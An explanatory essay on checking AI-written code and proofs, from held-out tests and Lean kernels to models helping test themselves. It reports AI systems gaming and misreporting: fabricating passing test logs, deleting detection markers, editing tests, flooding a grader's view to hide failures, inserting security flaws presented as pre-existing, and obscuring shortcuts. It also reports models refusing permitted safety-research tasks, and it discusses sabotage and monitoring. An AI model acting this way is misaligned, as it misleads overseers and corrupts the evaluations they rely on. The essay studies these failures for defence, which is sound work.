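The researchers found and reported the falsified evidence themselves. When a conversation grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command to run the tests and a log showing that they all passed, without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the false log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested. The benchmark scores did not depend on these logs because the benchmark ran its own tests.

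Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this behavior in itself. They added markers to the agent's record whenever it actually used a tool. The agent lost points if the markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model had imitated a tool's output. One version partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two changes, but it had removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer identify the false logs that remained.

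The researchers caught this because they had kept a record of every change. They also hid the detection code from the agent, because the agent gamed the score more often when it could read that code. But hiding the code did not prevent the perfect false score, because the agent could edit the part of the program that contained the markers. Separate control therefore has to cover both the check and the evidence it uses.

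Sakana AI's web page describes both the false logs and the missing markers as reward hacking. The paper more carefully classes the logs as hallucination and only the removal of the markers as "objective hacking". The distinction matters for the remedy. A reliable record of which tools ran would expose a false log, provided the agent couldn't edit the record.

### Held-out tests and separate control

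Held-out tests and separate control protect against different failures. The compiler that stored its answers failed every held-out test, but locking the visible tests would not have stopped it, because it never changed them. A kernel that reads the right answer from memory would also pass a held-out test if the same flawed evaluation ran it, so catching it requires an evaluation it can't interfere with.

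In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced shortcuts to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and restored performance on the original tasks. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing the tests, and less with models that put the workaround in the program. A team can avoid choosing between hiding and showing the tests by giving the agent some tests to work with and keeping others for the final decision.

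Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If the shop reports four failed tests to the agent after each round of repair, the agent could know all 20 after five rounds. The same happens more slowly if developers compare many versions on the held-out tests and keep the best. Returning a single counterexample without the test code, as Sion and April do, slows the leak of information about the tests but doesn't stop it.

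Some cheaper changes made a large difference in ImpossibleBench. The figures below come from tasks in which the tests contradicted each other.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Real projects | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Real projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% |
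| Option to stop and ask for a person | Real projects | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Real projects | o3 | 49% → 12% |

The option to stop is promising because an agent with an impossible task otherwise has no acceptable way to end the loop. However, it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Both changes also depend on the agent's cooperation, so they don't replace an evaluation that the agent can't alter.

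Another defence is to have a model read the record of the agent's work. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the agent said it was following a faulty test to keep the program compatible with older code. Zhao and colleagues report that in *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, model judges detected it better than held-out tests did. But *EvilGenie* also uses short puzzles, where these judges do best.

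Asking an agent to check its own progress for reward hacking is less dependable. In the SpecBench team's earlier study, having the agent do this after each apparent improvement reduced the reward hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels, but the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Comparing a model's scores on several benchmarks can reveal a problem without anyone inspecting the code. Adams, Patankar and Martin's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on one coding benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, so the team suspected a loophole and found one in the task files. A loophole shared by all the benchmarks would have been much harder to notice.

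### When there is no gap

Strong models do not always exploit the tests. Sion and April found no gap in their main study, which used small programs and precise specifications. The gaps in SpecBench were also smallest on small programs. Neither result shows how current models behave on very large projects, where people are least able to read all the code.

A gap can also come from the held-out tests. In a pilot with 20 short tasks, Sion and April found a gap in only one. Its held-out tests required a particular result for a negative number, which the specification had not defined. Similarly, if the shop's held-out tests allowed customers to return Christmas presents in January, a program that followed the written 30-day rule exactly would fail those tests.

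## Does a machine-checked proof settle the matter?

Tests, including held-out ones, try a program on only some inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. A computer can check the proof without relying on a language model's judgement, but the check only shows that a particular formal statement is true. Somebody still has to write a statement that correctly describes what the program should do.

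### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that such proofs have so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

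This short Lean theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement. It assumes that m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b, and it concludes that m + n is twice some number c. The check then runs as follows:

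1. The two `obtain` lines take the numbers a and b from the assumptions.
2. The last line proposes a + b as the number c. It calls `omega`, a program that looks for proofs in simple arithmetic, to show that m + n = 2(a + b).
3. Lean turns these instructions into a complete proof in which every step names the rule it uses.
4. A small program called the *kernel* goes through the complete proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules.

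If a model had proposed a + b + 1 instead, `omega` would have found no proof. If `omega` had a bug and produced a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't have to trust `omega` or the model.

This arrangement suits an unreliable producer. Suppose only 1% of a model's proofs are right, and the kernel accepts every right proof and one wrong proof in a million. An accepted proof is then right about 99.99% of the time. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), an agent that worked this way resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones.

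People also can't read proofs as fast as models now write them. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had written in 11 days. Anyone who trusts a proof that long has to rely almost entirely on the checker and the formal statement of the theorem.

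### When the statement is wrong

Lean can't tell whether a statement is the one its author intended, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless version in Lean might read

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

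This statement is false because ℕ includes zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake would probably be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a formal statement that did not match the conjecture it was supposed to express. The Goldbach conjecture, which is about writing even numbers as the sum of two primes, needs an exact equation, but Karazoupis replaced it with a subtraction. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.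 Yet of the 999,998 even numbers tested, 3 + 3 gave the correct sum for only one. More kernels would not have revealed the mismatch, because they would have checked the same altered statement.

Similar mistakes happen by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure AI provers. Its tools reported 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems. A computer could confirm the fault in 398 of these findings, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a model can "solve" such a problem without doing the intended mathematics. Other faults made problems impossible to solve, so the errors could lower a model's score as well as raise it.

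These counts aren't an error rate for translation by models, because many findings were only warnings and some problems appeared in several versions. In an early direct measurement, Wu and colleagues reported in 2022 that OpenAI's Codex had translated about 25% of a sample of competition problems perfectly into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Codex is now very old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

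Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

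An expert can usually compare a formal statement with its informal version easily, but not when the statement depends on long definitions. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions of the list's exceptional groups, and he considered the successful proof the best evidence that the statement is right. His view is reasonable for a theorem that gives an exact list, since leaving out a group would normally make the theorem false. A successful proof would be much weaker evidence if a wrong definition could leave the theorem true but less interesting.

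### When the paper and the Lean code differ

A model that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe a user who gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factorisation in its Lean proof, which passed. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

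Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code proving that solutions can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a quantity using four additional derivatives, but the closest result in the code needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's lemma is false, and the difference doesn't affect the theorem that Lean checked. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma can't rely on the Lean check to support it, because Lean checked only the weaker version.

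They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but it doesn't stop an expert from checking a particular statement.

### Extra assumptions

Every Lean proof may use three standard axioms. A proof can also declare its own axioms, and one that declared the desired theorem as an axiom would pass immediately. Lean's `#print axioms` command exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including the placeholder that Lean inserts for an unfinished proof.

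A team may add an extra axiom in good faith, for example by assuming a published theorem that would take too long to prove in Lean. But Rute (2025) argued in a discussion among Lean users that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Lean's kernel takes a proof's assumptions as given, so a machine-checked proof can still rest on false ones. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, relied on results from the literature, and the team asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to spend several hours attacking them. The agent had to find a counterexample to one of these results, or use them to prove something stronger than the team thought possible. It didn't find a stronger proof, but it did find wrong claims in what the team had taken from two of the sources. In one case the source was wrong and the team had copied the error faithfully into Lean. In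 the other, the Lean version didn't match the source. The team then removed the assumptions one by one by proving them in Lean.

### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. He and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

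The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

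Two kernels with separate origins still gave much better protection than one. An OpenAI cybersecurity system later found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the other kernel, nanoda, caught all of them. But a capable model can search for a combination of bugs that gets a false proof past both kernels, so the chance of this happening may be far higher than the kernels' failure rate on ordinary mistakes.

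Other tools around the kernel can fail too. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that let a Lean command report success on a theorem without the usual kernel check. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a proved theorem. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how a bug in Lean's handling of text made them appear beside a nonsensical proof of a few lines.

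*Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends stronger checks for proofs that may be misleading, including any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks | Lean reports that its kernel accepted this theorem |
| List of axioms | Exposes extra axioms and unfinished proofs anywhere the theorem depends on them |
| Replay of the stored proof | Catches code that added theorems without sending them through the kernel |
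| Comparator, with a second kernel | Catches altered statements, malicious code and bugs that affect only one kernel |

For the last check, someone writes the statement in a separate, trusted file and lists the axioms the proof may use, as described on the tool Comparator's page in Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its code can't do damage, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, Comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly the trusted statement and runs it through the kernels. The check is under separate control because the producer's code can't reach the part of Comparator that accepts or rejects the proof.

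*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has come with four additional kernels since October 2026. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction. This proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checks the proof, which is partly circular because a bug in that kernel could let through an invalid proof about con-leche. Checking the same proof with kernels of different origins would reduce this risk.

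### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

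The proof had an unusually good specification. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described more than a year earlier. The proof's producer therefore had no part in writing the statement, and experts had examined it before anyone had a proof to defend.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the first checks with Claude Code and published the results on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which matters because an altered copy could have changed the definition of the zeta function. Nanoda and a current version of con-leche accepted the exported proof. Older versions of con-leche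 and its sister kernel, con-ron, neither accepted nor rejected it because they didn't support one of its definitions.

The official kernel was still checking the export that evening. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement the next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists that kernel among those that accepted the proof, along with con-ron and several others. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Two separate tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis.

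Claude helped find the proof, ran Sutherland's checks and had earlier written con-leche. If its verdict had been the only evidence, a model would have been approving its own work. But Bailey's kernel and the official one accepted the same file, and other people repeated the checks. The Lean version that compiled the proof still had the bug that Ilunga exploited, so the checks on the export gave assurance that the blue marks could not.

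In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), written a week before the release, Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman wants to study a result personally before claiming to know it. This is a fair point about understanding. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted five days after the release that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers. But the check is better evidence that the theorem is true than most appeals to authority, because outsiders can repeat it. Sutherland's instructions for con-leche call for about 50 GB of memory, and the run takes less than four minutes on a large machine.

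Some proofs are harder to recheck. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 500 GB, so the check depended on equipment from the company that produced the proof.

### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof in number theory. Every whole number greater than 1 factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems, and the *class group* measures how far it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. DeepMind proved one of their predictions, that part of the class group, the 5-torsion subgroup, has an average size of exactly 2 in number systems built from the square roots of negative numbers.

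Two systems of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work with the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题* that Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers and their proofs in Lean, and that all of them passed Lean's check without extra axioms. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that the papers run to 261 pages and that DeepMind had not released the Lean code by 5 December.

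| | Riemann hypothesis | Cohen–Lenstra case |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Alpöge and Claude | Cogentic and Aletheia2, with Pagano |
| Source of the formal statement | Mathlib, before the proof | Cogentic |
| Public material | Lean code and a four-page note | 261 pages of papers |
| Who ran the computer check | Sutherland and many others | DeepMind |

Both proofs passed a check by a separate method. The Riemann proof also had a separately written statement and a separately controlled check, while in DeepMind's case the producer wrote the statement and the company ran the check. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) points out that outside researchers can't yet reproduce the result. They can read the papers, but a Lean check doesn't guarantee every lemma in the accompanying text, as the mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work show. Releasing the code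 would solve most of this, because number theorists could compare the formal statement with the conjecture, and anyone with a large enough computer could run the proof through other kernels.

### Compilers that compile themselves

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler, the program that turns its source code into something a computer can run. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how a compiler can undermine everything built with it. The attack in Thompson's lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" has three steps:

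1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. Compile this version once, then delete both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the working compiler is still corrupted, and using it to compile the clean source produces another corrupted compiler. Neither reading the source nor rebuilding the compiler with itself will ever reveal the attack.

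David A. Wheeler described a remedy in 2005 called *diverse double-compiling*. It uses a second compiler with a different origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source prescribes, although its machine code will look different.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new program, bit by bit, with the one that the suspect compiler produces from the same source.

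If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted, both programs come from the same source through compilers that follow the same instructions, so they should be identical. If it is corrupted, only its copy will contain the hidden changes. The second compiler may have bugs, as long as they don't affect this source and it doesn't contain the same attack. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as the second.

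Lean's developers use an idea similar to Wheeler's. They had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language with its own compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. De Moura argues that Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is better protected against compiler bugs. Unlike Wheeler's method, this one compares the kernels' verdicts rather than the programs themselves.

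Comparing the results of unrelated tools also works for AI-written software wherever a step has one exact result. A team can build an agent's code with two unrelated sets of tools, or check a proof with unrelated kernels, and investigate any difference. Nobody has to judge the model's code to make the comparison. But matching builds show only that the program corresponds to its source code, including any mistakes in it.

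The remedy doesn't carry over to writing the program. Two uncompromised compilers must produce identical programs in Wheeler's last step, but two good models can write quite different programs from the same specification. A team can only compare how those programs behave, and the programs may fail on the same inputs, as happened in the experiments with N-version programming. It is also harder to establish that two models are unrelated than that two compilers are.

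## Can a developer trust tests that the tested model helped to build?

AI developers use their own models to write and repair software, including the software that tests new models. Anthropic reported that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It disclosed this in the system card, the report on testing that it published with the model in February 2026.

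Anthropic has acknowledged that a *misaligned* model, one with goals its developers did not intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". The company also warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was developing mitigations.

The measurements mattered because Anthropic's safety policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher there. Opus 4.6 scored so well on the automated tests that they could not rule this ability out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey, in which none of 16 employees believed the model could do the job. It still prepared a report on sabotage risks.

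### No evidence of dangerous goals

Anthropic thought the practice posed no significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

A lack of evidence that a model has dangerous goals is reassuring only if the tests would have revealed them. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models have dangerous goals, and sound tests catch 16 of them and fail no harmless ones. Four dangerous models remain among the 984 that pass, or 0.4%. If dangerous models can alter the tests so that half of those 16 pass, 12 remain among 992, or 1.2%. If they can make all 16 pass, every model passes and 2% are dangerous, the same as before testing.

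How circular Anthropic's argument is depends on which tests Opus 4.6 repaired, and the disclosure doesn't identify them. The danger described in the disclosure concerns capability tests, but the evidence about the model's goals comes from a separate *alignment assessment*, which looks for behaviour such as deception and sabotage. If Opus 4.6 worked only on the capability tests, the argument isn't circular. Some evidence also came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, and from Anthropic's study of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, rather than from the company's own tests.

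The scores are weak evidence against sabotage. Sabotage aimed at avoiding stricter safeguards would lower the scores, but Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds on short tasks. A small distortion, or a mistake that made the scores too high, could still have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's confidence in its training doesn't depend on the tests of Opus 4.6. But that confidence presumably comes from experience with earlier models, which Claude models also increasingly helped to test.

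A more serious weakness is that both reasons concern dangerous, coherent goals, but a model can corrupt a test without having any. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card's finding that, on difficult agent tasks, the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or given unexpected responses. If it did this while debugging a test, it could produce a false score even without a goal of being released. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but noted mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

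### What can go wrong in each job

A model can do several jobs in its own assessment, and different errors can pass unseen in each.

| Job | Honest mistake | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | Leaving out dangers that the model doesn't recognise | Leaving out situations in which the model would misbehave |
| Running scenarios | Playing the user so badly that the test becomes obvious | Steering the conversation away from trouble |
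| Grading transcripts | Accepting an error that the grader would have made too | Passing misconduct that the grader has noticed |
| Repairing the harness | "Correcting" a sound test because the model failed it | Adding a rule that discards certain failures |
| Analysing results | Leaving a rare but serious case out of a summary | Explaining a real failure away as a technical fault |
| Reviewing the report | Missing a problem that nobody has discussed | Approving a misleading omission |

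Honest repairs can also bias a score. Suppose a harness has ten bugs that turn passes into failures and ten that turn failures into passes. A team that asks the model to investigate its failures may fix most of the bugs that lowered the score and none of those that raised it. The score will be too high, even though every repair was correct. People who debug tests also tend to investigate failures rather than passes, but a model can make more changes than anyone has time to read. Investigating a random sample of passes as well would reduce the bias.

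Involving the tested model can also improve a test. In Sion and April's experiment, the producer's objections exposed a harness that was failing correct programs.

Graders can fail because of how they receive evidence. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a task in which a grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of the record and sent the model back to work if it saw failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the grader's message and decided that some of the failures didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and tried to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic found such attempts very rare, and here the model was trying to finish a task, not to conceal a danger. But a safety grader with the same limit could be tricked the same way, and a model that maintained the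 harness would know about the limit.

Anthropic reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, when asked to find security flaws in a program, occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as if they were already there. This happened only in isolated environments, and Anthropic saw no clear case in the final version. If a team asked such a model why a test was failing, it might give a convincing account of a bug it had just added.

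Some errors in system cards are ordinary reporting mistakes. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of one benchmark, but the published scores did not yet include that change. There is no indication that a model caused the error. The description was plausible, so a reviewer could have caught the error only by comparing the text with the code or records of the actual runs.

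### Later system cards

Anthropic introduced its clearest safeguard with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Previously, staff could use a new version in agentic tools as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, a team first tested the model for 24 hours while only a small group had access. This was meant to keep a misaligned model from acting against the company from inside its systems. The delay also prevents an untested model from using agentic tools to alter the software that will test it.

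The team ran about a dozen checks in parallel. In one, it replayed a week of staff coding requests. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that define it. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when Anthropic monitored the model's use within the company. It observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, which took reckless shortcuts and at times tried to obscure what they had done. According to Anthropic, the tests missed this behaviour because the model that simulates users and tools imitates very long sessions poorly, the worst behaviours are rare, and people with only one day to test concentrate on blatant failures.

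Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks and had no hidden aim, so the 24-hour test may have given the correct result about its goals. But the episode weakens Anthropic's earlier argument for Opus 4.6. A model can misbehave seriously even when a search for dangerous goals finds none, and tests of the model's tendencies had rated every version of Mythos Preview as less risky than Opus 4.6.

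By the time of Opus 4.8, other Claude models were doing much of the testing. In the audit, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals each probed Opus 4.8 using about 1,300 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions, for about 2,600 sessions in total. A separate model scored Opus 4.8's behaviour. Opus 4.7 also summarised several hundred thousand records from Opus 4.8's training and rated how concerning each summary was. Researchers then reviewed summaries and related records.

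This is better than letting the tested model do the same jobs, because Opus 4.8 couldn't simply pass itself. The two investigators generally agreed, and replacing one with the other would not have reversed any significant comparison between models. But both investigators are Claude models, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions, which Anthropic's test for self-preference can't detect.

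Anthropic has also had Mythos Preview review drafts of its alignment assessments. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that the review for Opus 4.7 described the assessment as put together under time pressure, with less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed.

For Opus 4.8, the reviewer could search many of Anthropic's internal discussions. It found no false statements but noted that no evaluation specifically tested for *training-gaming*, in which a model tries to satisfy the training process instead of doing what its developers want. This gap was relevant because, in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements and published the review.

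The reviewer needed special instructions to stay independent of its own earlier work. Without them, it found information about its review for Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid that material. A reviewer that compares a draft with internal discussions is also unlikely to report a problem that nobody in those discussions has noticed.

In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. This counts in favour of its process, because it shows that the assessment can reach unfavourable conclusions.

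### Do models sabotage safety research?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models for the kind of sabotage Anthropic had in mind. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, which directly preceded Opus 4.6.

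Each model received a task that would change or monitor an AI model's behaviour, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. Some tasks had aims the assistant might dislike, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, while others had ordinary aims, such as improving a model's mathematics. In some versions the research was on the assistant itself, so success could lead to its replacement. The assistant worked either with a user or alone. In every task it could deliberately do poor work, which would generally leave the other model less changed or closer to the assistant's own values.

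A test then ran as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the evaluator, read a description of the scenario.
2. It wrote the user's messages and invented the results of the assistant's tools.
3. If the assistant refused or suspected a test, the evaluator could rewind the conversation and try another approach.
4. A language model judged whether the assistant had sabotaged the task.
5. People read a sample of the conversations that the judge had flagged.

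Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. The judge flagged a small share of the conversations, but every flagged conversation that people checked was a false alarm. In most of them, the assistant had given reasonable grounds for a choice that wasn't the best one. This gives some outside support to Anthropic's belief that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, at least in the models just before Opus 4.6.

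The Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, mainly because they objected to the aim of the research. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from the institute's staff to format text that described the test scenarios. An open refusal is far less dangerous than secretly poor work, because the researcher knows about it. However, a hurried team could still give up on tests that its model won't help build.

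The absence of sabotage is weaker evidence if the models knew they were in a test. Souly and colleagues built their simulation to resemble Claude Code, and on ordinary coding tasks even the best model could tell it from real sessions only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models were much better at recognizing the sabotage scenarios as simulated, often because the work seemed unusually sensitive. Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, compared with 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 preview. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility, but the institute couldn't read that model's reasoning.

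Newer models have the same problem. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. When the company suppressed Opus 4.7's internal signs of recognising a test, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models, according to longform.social. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident it isn't being tested could pass all of these evaluations.

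The institute had separate control and did not gain from a pass, but its verifier was not fully separate, because Sonnet 4.5 was both the evaluator and one of the four models under test. Sonnet 4.5 had also been instructed to look for misalignment, which led it to unintentionally turn some harmless tasks into objectionable ones. For example, a project to improve a model's mathematics became one to do students' homework for them. When Souly and colleagues removed that instruction, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, though the Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly more often.

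The study also leaves the judge's false-acceptance rate unknown. The reported human review covered conversations the judge had flagged, so it can't show how much sabotage the judge missed. Souly and colleagues found the judge hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to learn from.

### Could people do the checking instead?

Mowshowitz complained that most of the Opus 4.6 system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only a few days. He added that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. His review also quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who wanted independent evaluators with real authority because "transparency is not a substitute for oversight".

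Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, described Anthropic as "marking their own homework". He applied this criticism to the staff survey as well as the automated tests, because employees may feel professional and social pressure to agree. He noted that only 11 of the 16 respondents had given a strong signal at first. An employee's verdict is therefore separate from the model's but still subject to the company's incentives.

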